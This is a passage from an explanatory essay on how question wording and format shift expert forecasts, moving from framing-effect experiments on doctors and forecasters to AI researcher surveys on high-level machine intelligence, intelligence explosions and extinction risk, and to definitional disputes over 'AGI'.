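The combined effect is fairly large. Researchers often express it as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, put it at 0.44 for risky choices. Kühberger reports 0.31 from his own 1998 meta-analysis, 0.52 from an update that corrected for publication bias, and 0.60 from a replication project that combined results from many laboratories. An effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. Wording matters less in persuasive messages, where stressing the benefits of acting rather than the drawbacks of not acting makes a difference of only about 0.1.

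### Doctors, philosophers and analysts

Tversky and Kahneman mentioned seeing the same reversal among physicians and university faculty. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living instead of the probability of dying.

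McNeil and colleagues also varied whether people knew which treatment was which. People found surgery substantially more attractive when it was named than when it was an unnamed treatment with the same figures. This difference fails the strict test for the effect of a loaded word, because physicians who saw the name could reasonably use knowledge of surgery that the figures left out. "Singularity" may similarly make forecasters think of things that a survey's definition doesn't mention, so experimenters would have to check which event people had in mind before attributing their answers to the word.

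Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that philosophers were no less affected by wording than other academics, even though philosophers work with puzzles like the disease problem and many of them know about framing effects. The study gave versions of the problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was a little wider for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

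Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much. Being familiar with framing effects, as 62% of the philosophers said they were, didn't help. The 13% who claimed expertise on the subject did no better, though they were a small group.

Everyone then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers moved closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this counts against the "at least 200" reading, because the words should have meant the same thing the second time. The shift also means that one question can influence the answer to the next, so the order of questions in a survey can matter.

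Other professionals have not done better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more likely than students to show a framing effect in the disease problem. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment that more closely resembles the case of a loaded term. Philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing a word's usual associations when these were irrelevant in context. But they were just as prone to a bias in which such associations influence how people understand a sentence and what they conclude from it. If AI researchers are similar, they might still draw on the ordinary meaning of "singularity" even when the term is carefully defined.

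### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Unlike these professionals, the participants in a July 1982 study by Tversky and Kahneman had to make predictions. They were 115 people attending an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

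This is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them. Relations could also break down without an invasion, so a breakdown with an invasion can't be more probable than a breakdown alone. Forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. No individual forecaster was inconsistent, because each saw only one version of a question.

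The two descriptions differ in meaning, so the result isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. But the description that mentioned Poland should have received lower estimates, and it received higher ones. The mention of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a danger they had overlooked, which could justify the 0.47% estimate. If so, the other group's estimate was too low, and only because nobody had mentioned Poland to them.

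An intelligence explosion in Good's sense is a more specific event than superhuman AI, because it requires machines to become superhuman by designing better machines. It therefore can't be more likely to happen by any given year. Forecasters might still rate it as more likely if the mechanism makes the outcome easier to believe. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post about the Poland experiment, asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

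### Anchors and good stories

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Poland result partly by anchoring, in which people start from a number already in mind and adjust it, usually by too little. UCSF teaches doctors that anchoring can bias their estimates of how probable a disease is. In the Poland question, a natural starting point is how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union did invade. Suppose a forecaster puts that at 20% and the chance of an invasion at 0.5%, which makes the chance of both 0.1%. If the forecaster starts at 20% and lowers it only to 0.5% because an invasion is unlikely, the answer is five times too high.

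With "singularity", the anchor might be a famous date, such as Kurzweil's 2045. Someone who would otherwise have said 2080 might say 2065, and someone who would have said 2032 might say 2036. The word would then make some forecasts earlier and others later, and it would not affect the forecasts of people who had never heard of the date.

Another explanation is that people find an event more probable when they can easily imagine how it would come about. An invasion supplies a cause for the diplomatic break, and on this account forecasters mistake the ease of imagining that sequence for evidence that it will happen. In related experiments on crimes and motives, Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tended to raise the judged probability of an act if the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. They suspected that the oil effect was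 smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

"Recursive self-improvement" supplies a cause of this kind, so it should make rapid progress seem more probable and bring forecasts forward. This should happen mostly among people new to the idea, because AI researchers who think of automated research whenever they hear "AGI" already have the story in mind. "Singularity" doesn't supply a cause, and in Vinge's version nobody can picture what comes after it. If events seem more probable when they are easier to imagine, that word could make the event seem less probable and push forecasts later.

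### Support theory

More detail can raise a judged probability even when it doesn't make the event narrower. Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler developed, explains this by assuming that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Suppose people have to judge the probability of "death due to an accident". If the description instead lists traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident, they think of causes they had forgotten and pay more attention to the ones they had remembered. They then judge the probability to be higher, although the event is the same. In the Poland question, by contrast, the added detail was a further requirement, which narrowed the event.

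Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above". The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, which the short list had included in "none of the above". The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. This passes the strict test because the two lists cover the same possibilities.

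The same paper has an experiment that looks much more like forecasting an AI timeline. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
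| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

These outcomes cover every possibility and don't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the physicians' average estimates add up to 164%. Those who considered survival beyond ten years gave it an average of 69%, which implies a 31% chance of death within ten years. The averages for the other three outcomes put that chance at 95%. The experts' estimates for the same patient therefore seem to depend on how the question divides up the possible outcomes.

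The problem went away when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, half estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

For AI, the predicted effect depends on whether the question details how the event could happen or how it could fail to happen. The term "the singularity" puts the whole event into one word. Listing Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence should make it seem more probable, so a short, dramatic label could produce later forecasts than a long, dull description. Listing ways progress could stall, such as a chip shortage, a war or a decision not to build the next system, should move forecasts later.

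An average shift in one survey therefore wouldn't show what caused it. People might predict earlier dates because of an anchor, a good story or a longer list of routes. To identify anchoring, researchers could check whether forecasts both earlier and later than 2045 moved towards that year.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

Some psychologists deny that most framing effects are mistakes. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is a mistake only if the descriptions are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can't learn anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

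People are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example about a research team with 30 successes in 50 projects. People who had read that a team was strong were more likely to describe its record by its successes than people who had read that it was weak. A manager who gives a larger budget to a team with "30 successes" than to one with "20 failures" may be responding sensibly to what the wording suggests about the speaker's opinion. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same explanation for why people prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat".

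The reply is convincing for cups, teams and beef, but it doesn't yet explain the disease problem, where the same wording applies to both the certain option and the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown why a speaker's talking about lives saved should favour one option over the other.

They have another defence for such cases. People may have no settled preference between saving 200 lives for certain and gambling on saving 600, in which case neither choice is wrong and the wording can harmlessly decide between them. Forecasts are different, because an event has a date whether or not the forecaster has a settled opinion. Still, a forecaster might find every year from 2035 to 2050 about equally plausible as a median, and answer 2035 under one wording and 2050 under another. Neither answer would be clearly irrational, but a reader comparing them would see a fifteen-year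 disagreement that didn't exist.

Redelmeier and colleagues considered whether doctors might have taken the question itself as a sign that the outcome was reasonably likely. The evidence suggests that this doesn't explain their results. If it did, the students who judged survival and those who judged death should both have guessed too high, but their answers added up to 99%. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. In experiments outside medicine, the effect appeared even when people knew that the experimenters had picked the outcome at random.

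In ordinary conversation, a colleague who says "intelligence explosion" probably takes the idea more seriously than one who says "progress in AI", so a listener who respects that colleague's judgement could reasonably adjust their forecast a little. An experiment assigns the phrases at random, so the wording isn't evidence of what the experimenter believes. Respondents who don't know this may still be reasonable in adjusting their forecasts, but the wording gives them no information about AI that would make those forecasts more accurate. Researchers could test for this information leakage by telling some respondents that the wording was chosen at random. If the effect disappeared for them, the other respondents had probably been treating the wording as evidence of the experimenter's beliefs.

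### From treatments to dates

The disease and cancer experiments are the least applicable to AI timelines because they test what people prefer when they are told the probabilities, whereas AI forecasters must estimate them. The Poland and heart attack experiments are better guides because the participants had to judge what would happen. But the forecasters were considering very improbable events within a single year, and the physicians knew of many similar patients. There is no previous case of AI overtaking people, so AI forecasters might rely more on the event's description, although these experiments don't test that.

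Expertise seems to protect judgement from wording mainly when people can see two descriptions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training made much the same errors as novices when each person saw one version, and did better only when the question made the comparison obvious. They also showed 24 physicians that they had made conjunction errors, which means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. The physicians knew the rule but hadn't noticed that it applied. An AI researcher who sees only one version of a survey question has no other version to compare it with.

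Changing the format of a question can reduce errors more than training does. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. The error rate dropped to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could similarly estimate the chance of superhuman AI by any route before estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion. Asking for counts is harder to apply to AI forecasts, because they concern a single future rather than a group of cases.

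How many years a loaded term adds to or takes off a forecast depends on how uncertain the forecaster already was about the date. Suppose the term raises someone's probability of AGI by 2045 from 50% to 60%. If their probability rises by two percentage points a year around that date, their median moves five years earlier. If it rises by half a point a year, the median moves twenty years earlier. Surveys of AI researchers are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than any experiment on doctors.

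## How much do experts' AI forecasts change with the wording of the question?

Several surveys of AI researchers have given different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so they are more direct evidence of how wording affects AI forecasts than experiments with doctors or students. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents.

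The 2023 figures appear to be the latest public results in the series. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt.

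Each respondent gave three answers that paired a probability with a number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the years in which the average probability reached 10% and 50%.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Respondents | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 |
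| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. This 69-year gap was smaller than those in the earlier surveys, which were 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart in 2023.

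This looks absurd because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the 2016 survey, called the two questions "logically similar". If they describe the same event, replacing "tasks" with "occupations" delays the forecast by about 70 years, a very large framing effect.

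But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because the two groups' questions also differed in other ways. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents gave dates for the automation of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. The HLMI group answered no such questions. Someone who has just written that machines will need a century to replace mathematicians would contradict themselves by forecasting that all occupations will be automatable in 25 years.

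Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL could allow for a war or an economic collapse. This may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the average probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051. By then the HLMI group's average had passed 50%. The assumption alone could account for this difference only if respondents saw at least a 60% chance of a disruption before 2051 bad enough to prevent full automation by then. Nothing else in the survey suggests that most of them were that pessimistic.

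Respondents may also have understood the words differently. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that people might think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". Respondents might also have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction. To the extent that either is true, the gap reflects different definitions, and both groups could have had the same future in mind.

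Other answers suggest that the HLMI date may be the outlier. A separate question in 2023 was about AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. The average forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, three years later than HLMI. In the 2016 survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. HLMI covers every task, so neither of these should come later. When asked about a single concrete task or job, people seem to think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

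Researchers could settle much of this by varying the definition, the preceding questions about jobs and the assumption about science independently. That would take eight versions of the survey, and the 2,488 people who forecast either HLMI or FAOL in 2023 would have been enough for about 311 per version.

Until someone does this, which date people quote matters a great deal, and they mostly quote the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Of those, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

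### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The same survey contains a much cleaner comparison, between two randomly assigned halves of the respondents who were given the same definition of HLMI and the same assumption about science. One half stated in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" format). The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" format).

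Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should report this whether the question fixes the probability and asks for the year or fixes the year and asks for the probability. Yet the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) for the 875 people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) for the 837 given fixed years. Because the two formats are logically equivalent, this difference meets the strict test for a framing effect.

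The fitted curves didn't create the difference, because it is just as large in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated:

| Fixed probabilities | Median answer | Fixed years | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

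The typical respondent put a 50% chance at 20 years in one format and at 40 years in the other. Forecasts for single occupations differed in the same way. In the fixed-years format, the median answer gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of people put the 50% chance at 2043 or sooner.

Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the effect isn't limited to one sample. Nobody has established why it happens. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities format presupposes that the event will happen eventually. A sceptic can easily give a 0% chance within 10 years and 5% within 40, but has to write "never" when asked how many years it will take for the chance to reach 90%. Some respondents did write "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years,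 but others may have felt they should give an ordinary number. Respondents might also anchor on the listed years.

No one knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines two quite different sets of answers. The formats differ by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That shift is still informative because the HLMI question and the mix of formats stayed the same. In 2023, people who had published at the two conferences covered in 2022 also gave almost the same HLMI date as people from the four added venues.

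### An easier definition that made no difference

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition is less demanding than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI because it leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks, compares machines with a typical worker, and doesn't require them to be cheaper. All else being equal, machines should meet it sooner.

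The 289 respondents gave the easier target a 50% chance of being met by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, the corresponding date for the stricter definition was 2058. So the forecast for the easier target was no earlier, at least across surveys three years apart.

They also asked people who had taken part in 2016 to forecast again using the original, stricter definition. The 49 whose answers they could match now put the 50% date at 2076, up from 2062. A stricter definition should produce a later date, and 2076 is 16 years later than the date for the easier definition in the same survey. But the two groups weren't assigned at random, 49 people is a small sample, and the change from 2062 was not statistically significant.

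Lowering the bar from every task to 90% of tasks seems to have changed forecasts very little, which is odd given that forecasts for tasks and for occupations differ by about 70 years. Respondents may read definitions less closely than the people who write them, and answer according to a general idea of "human-level AI". If so, a more precise definition won't necessarily make the forecast more precise.

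Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of format as AI Impacts. They write that questions with fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter, but this appears to be a mistake, because their estimate of −0.570 on a logarithmic scale means timelines about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, and they ask anyone citing it to say so. Alone it would be weak evidence, but the effect has now appeared in the same direction in four surveys.

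A change of wording can even strengthen evidence that forecasts have shifted, if the new wording should have pushed them the other way. In a 2016 survey, respondents forecast when various AI milestones would be feasible. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when developers would achieve the milestones and make them public, which can't happen before they are feasible. The stricter wording should have made forecasts later, but they were earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered. The change in wording can't explain the earlier forecasts, although statistical tests of the difference gave mixed results.

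### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers because three percentages can't be averaged directly with three numbers of years. They used the gamma distribution, whose curve depends on two numbers, its shape and its scale. For example, someone giving the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format would say 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years closely matches those answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

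However, two adjustable numbers can't fit every set of three answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve cut the chance that the event would take longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in five thousand. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, because the method Grace and colleagues used to choose the curve barely penalises errors near 0% and 100%.

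The curve can also produce an answer that the respondent never gave. For FAOL, the median answers in the fixed-years format were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve that fits these answers well reaches 50% after about 158 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice, fits them equally well but reaches 50% after about 229 years. The three answers give no reason to prefer either date, because the question stopped at 50 years.

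The choice of curve matters much less for the group's combined forecast. Adamczewski tried several alternatives, including curves that pass exactly through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

The method of averaging respondents did change the forecast. Suppose three researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2050 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, so a confident minority strongly influences the early part of the forecast, and people who think the event may never happen strongly influence the later part. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so when the average is 50%, hardly any of them think the odds are even.

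He prefers the median, though he has very little confidence it is an improvement. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. With the original method, the 80% date is 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. Pooling makes sense if the two questions are about the same event, but if respondents took them to mean different things, 2073 isn't a forecast of either.

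The method of combining answers seems to matter more when few people respond. In 2016, 27 respondents forecast when AI would be able to write a bestselling book, and Grace and colleagues reported a 50% date of 2049. Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers by taking the median of the curves' two parameters, and reported 2059. For HLMI, which had many more respondents, the two methods gave 2061 and 2058. A ten-year gap between two surveys of a narrow milestone may therefore come from how each team combined the answers rather than from a change of opinion.

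### Even odds or one in ten?

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways. One version presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even", meaning 41–60%.

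In another version, respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically after HLMI. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. In the third, they estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

Someone could use the same survey to report that researchers think an intelligence explosion is as likely as not, or that they give it a one-in-ten chance. These answers are compatible because the questions differ. The argument for an explosion allows up to five years for it to happen, and a smooth curve through the estimates of 20% after two years and 80% after thirty gives about 35% after five. The argument is also only that the loop *could* have this effect, and it assumes AI already does nearly all the research. HLMI requires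 only that machines be able to do the research, so companies and governments might take years to hand it over.

Experts can also, without contradicting themselves, consider rapid technological progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI, because millions of cheap AI researchers no better than the best people might speed up science enormously. The question behind the 10% figure is closest to what Good meant by an intelligence explosion, since he expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind. But even this question leaves open whether machines would get there by designing better machines.

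Respondents disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, while 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The middle half of the probabilities given for vastly superhuman AI within two years ranged from 1% to 25%. The wording can't explain these differences between people who saw the same question, unless they understood it differently.

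### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, reported a far larger effect of format in 2023. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the result. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

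According to the FAQ, one of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Both the format and the examples changed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. People who think in percentages may not consider anything between 0% and 1%, while people who have just read about lightning may rate extinction as even less likely simply because they saw that number. We therefore can't tell from the huge gap which answer is closer to what people believe.

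The respondents were college graduates, not AI experts. Grace doubts that the same problem explains why AI researchers' median estimate of extinction risk is about 5%. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who haven't, although people may think a lot about the subject because they are already worried. To her knowledge, nobody has repeated the experiment.

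Forecasts of dates are probably less sensitive to the answer format. A 50% chance is easy to express in any format, and switching between fixed years and fixed probabilities changed the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a factor of two rather than hundreds of thousands. The risk is greater for small probabilities, such as the chance of superhuman AI within a year. Someone who answers "1%" might have answered "1 in 10,000" if the question had used another format.

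Some wording changes make hardly any difference. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of 1,329 researchers an extra example of AI safety research, about bias in AI models, before asking how much society should prioritise such work. The two groups' answers were practically identical.

The survey also had three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. When the question specified that this would happen within 100 years, the share fell to 41%, as it should for a narrower event. When the question instead specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the event was also narrower, but the share rose to 51% and the median probability rose from 5% to 10%.

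This resembles how forecasters rated a diplomatic break as more likely when the question mentioned an invasion of Poland. But a rise from 47% to 51% could easily be chance in groups of this size, so it doesn't show that mentioning "recursive self-improvement" would have the same effect by supplying a cause. The doubling of the median is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

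### A correction in 2025

Wording can also mislead when experts' answers are reported. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) considered scenarios for AI progress by 2030, including "slow" and "rapid" progress. They predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, although the experts hadn't given the probability of either scenario.

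The share of a panel that an expert expects to call AI progress rapid can differ a lot from the probability that progress will be rapid. One expert might be sure that progress will be so ambiguous that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might expect the panel to be unanimous, with a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid". If both report the average share they expect, both answer 23%, but only the second has given a probability of rapid progress in any clear sense. If the second expert reports the most likely share instead, the answer is 0%.

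The institute changed its report after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the blogger titotal later explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. By 2 December, the report said that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The experts' judgements stayed the same and only the description of them changed, so this was not a framing effect. But anyone who had compared the original 23% with a real probability from another survey would have found a false agreement or disagreement.

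The critic who started the discussion also thought that the scenarios might bias the answers. Even under "slow" progress, AI in 2030 could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. If that is the slowest option, respondents may conclude that fast progress is normal. One of the report's authors replied that people only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Neither reply shows how large any bias is. To measure it, the institute would need to give some experts a list that included a scenario with almost no progress. The author said that the panel was testing the effects of framing and would publish more about those tests.

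### The experiment that is missing

These studies vary definitions, formats, examples and question order. None randomly assigned some experts to see the word "singularity" or "recursive self-improvement" and others to see a neutral description of the same event. They therefore show that AI researchers' forecasts depend on how a question is asked, but not that these words make the forecasts earlier or later. The effect of format doesn't suggest which way the words would shift forecasts, since neither format contains a dramatic term.

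AI Impacts' question about the feedback loop, as Grace and colleagues print it, describes the argument without using the phrase "intelligence explosion". In a future survey, AI Impacts could tell a random half of respondents that this is often called an intelligence explosion or the singularity. Doing the same with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would test whether the terms change the dates respondents forecast.

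Such an experiment would need many people because researchers' forecasts differ so widely. Judging by the spread in Zhang and colleagues' data, a survey of about 290 people could reliably detect an effect only if it cut a 24-year forecast to about 14 years or stretched it to more than 40. With 1,714 people, the number who forecast HLMI in the 2023 survey, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be about five or six years.

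## How much of the disagreement about dates is about definitions?

Two forecasters who disagree about when "AGI" or "the singularity" will arrive can find out whether they mean the same thing by choosing one event, describing it without either word, and each giving a date for it. Any remaining difference between their dates is not due to how they define the term.

William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. James's friends argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means passing in front of the squirrel and then behind it, because the two always face each other. The friends agree about how the man and the squirrel moved. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people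 disagree about what a word means. As a rough test, he asks whether they would still disagree if they agreed on the meaning. He also suggests banning the word and seeing whether anything is left to argue about.

For AI, imagine that Ana and Ben expect exactly the same future, and that Clara expects slower progress:

| Share of office tasks AI does better than people | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
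| 50% | 2029 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 90% | 2034 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 99% | 2046 | 2046 | 2060 |

Ana predicts AGI by 2034 because she applies the term once AI reaches 90%, while Ben predicts 2046 because he waits for 99%. Their twelve-year disagreement disappears if they stop using the term "AGI".

Clara also waits for 99%, and says 2060. She and Ana are 26 years apart, but they would be only 8 years apart if both dated the 90% level, and 14 if both dated 99%. Definitions therefore account for either 18 or 12 of the 26 years, depending on which level they both date. There is no single correct share, because people who expect different rates of progress tend to move further apart as the threshold rises.

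Definitions can also hide a disagreement. If Clara used Ana's definition, she would say 2042, which looks close to Ben's 2046, even though she expects AI to take much longer than he does to reach every level in the table.

### One definition, several dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts for events it has defined. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, two of the group's forecasters changed their medians: Daniel Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid 2030. New evidence brought both dates forward by well over a year, but the two men were still about two years apart, even though they work together and use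 the same definition.

Some of that gap may have come from an assumption they hadn't discussed. In August the project acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had not made clear what its dates meant. They could have been dates for the real world, where a government might slow AI down, or for a world where AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project's supplementary material implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. Their forecasts now all assume that only technical difficulty slows progress. Forecasters therefore have to agree on the conditions as well as the event.

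*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay by people on opposite sides of the debate, uses a shared definition, but a far larger gap remains between their forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, like those of electricity.

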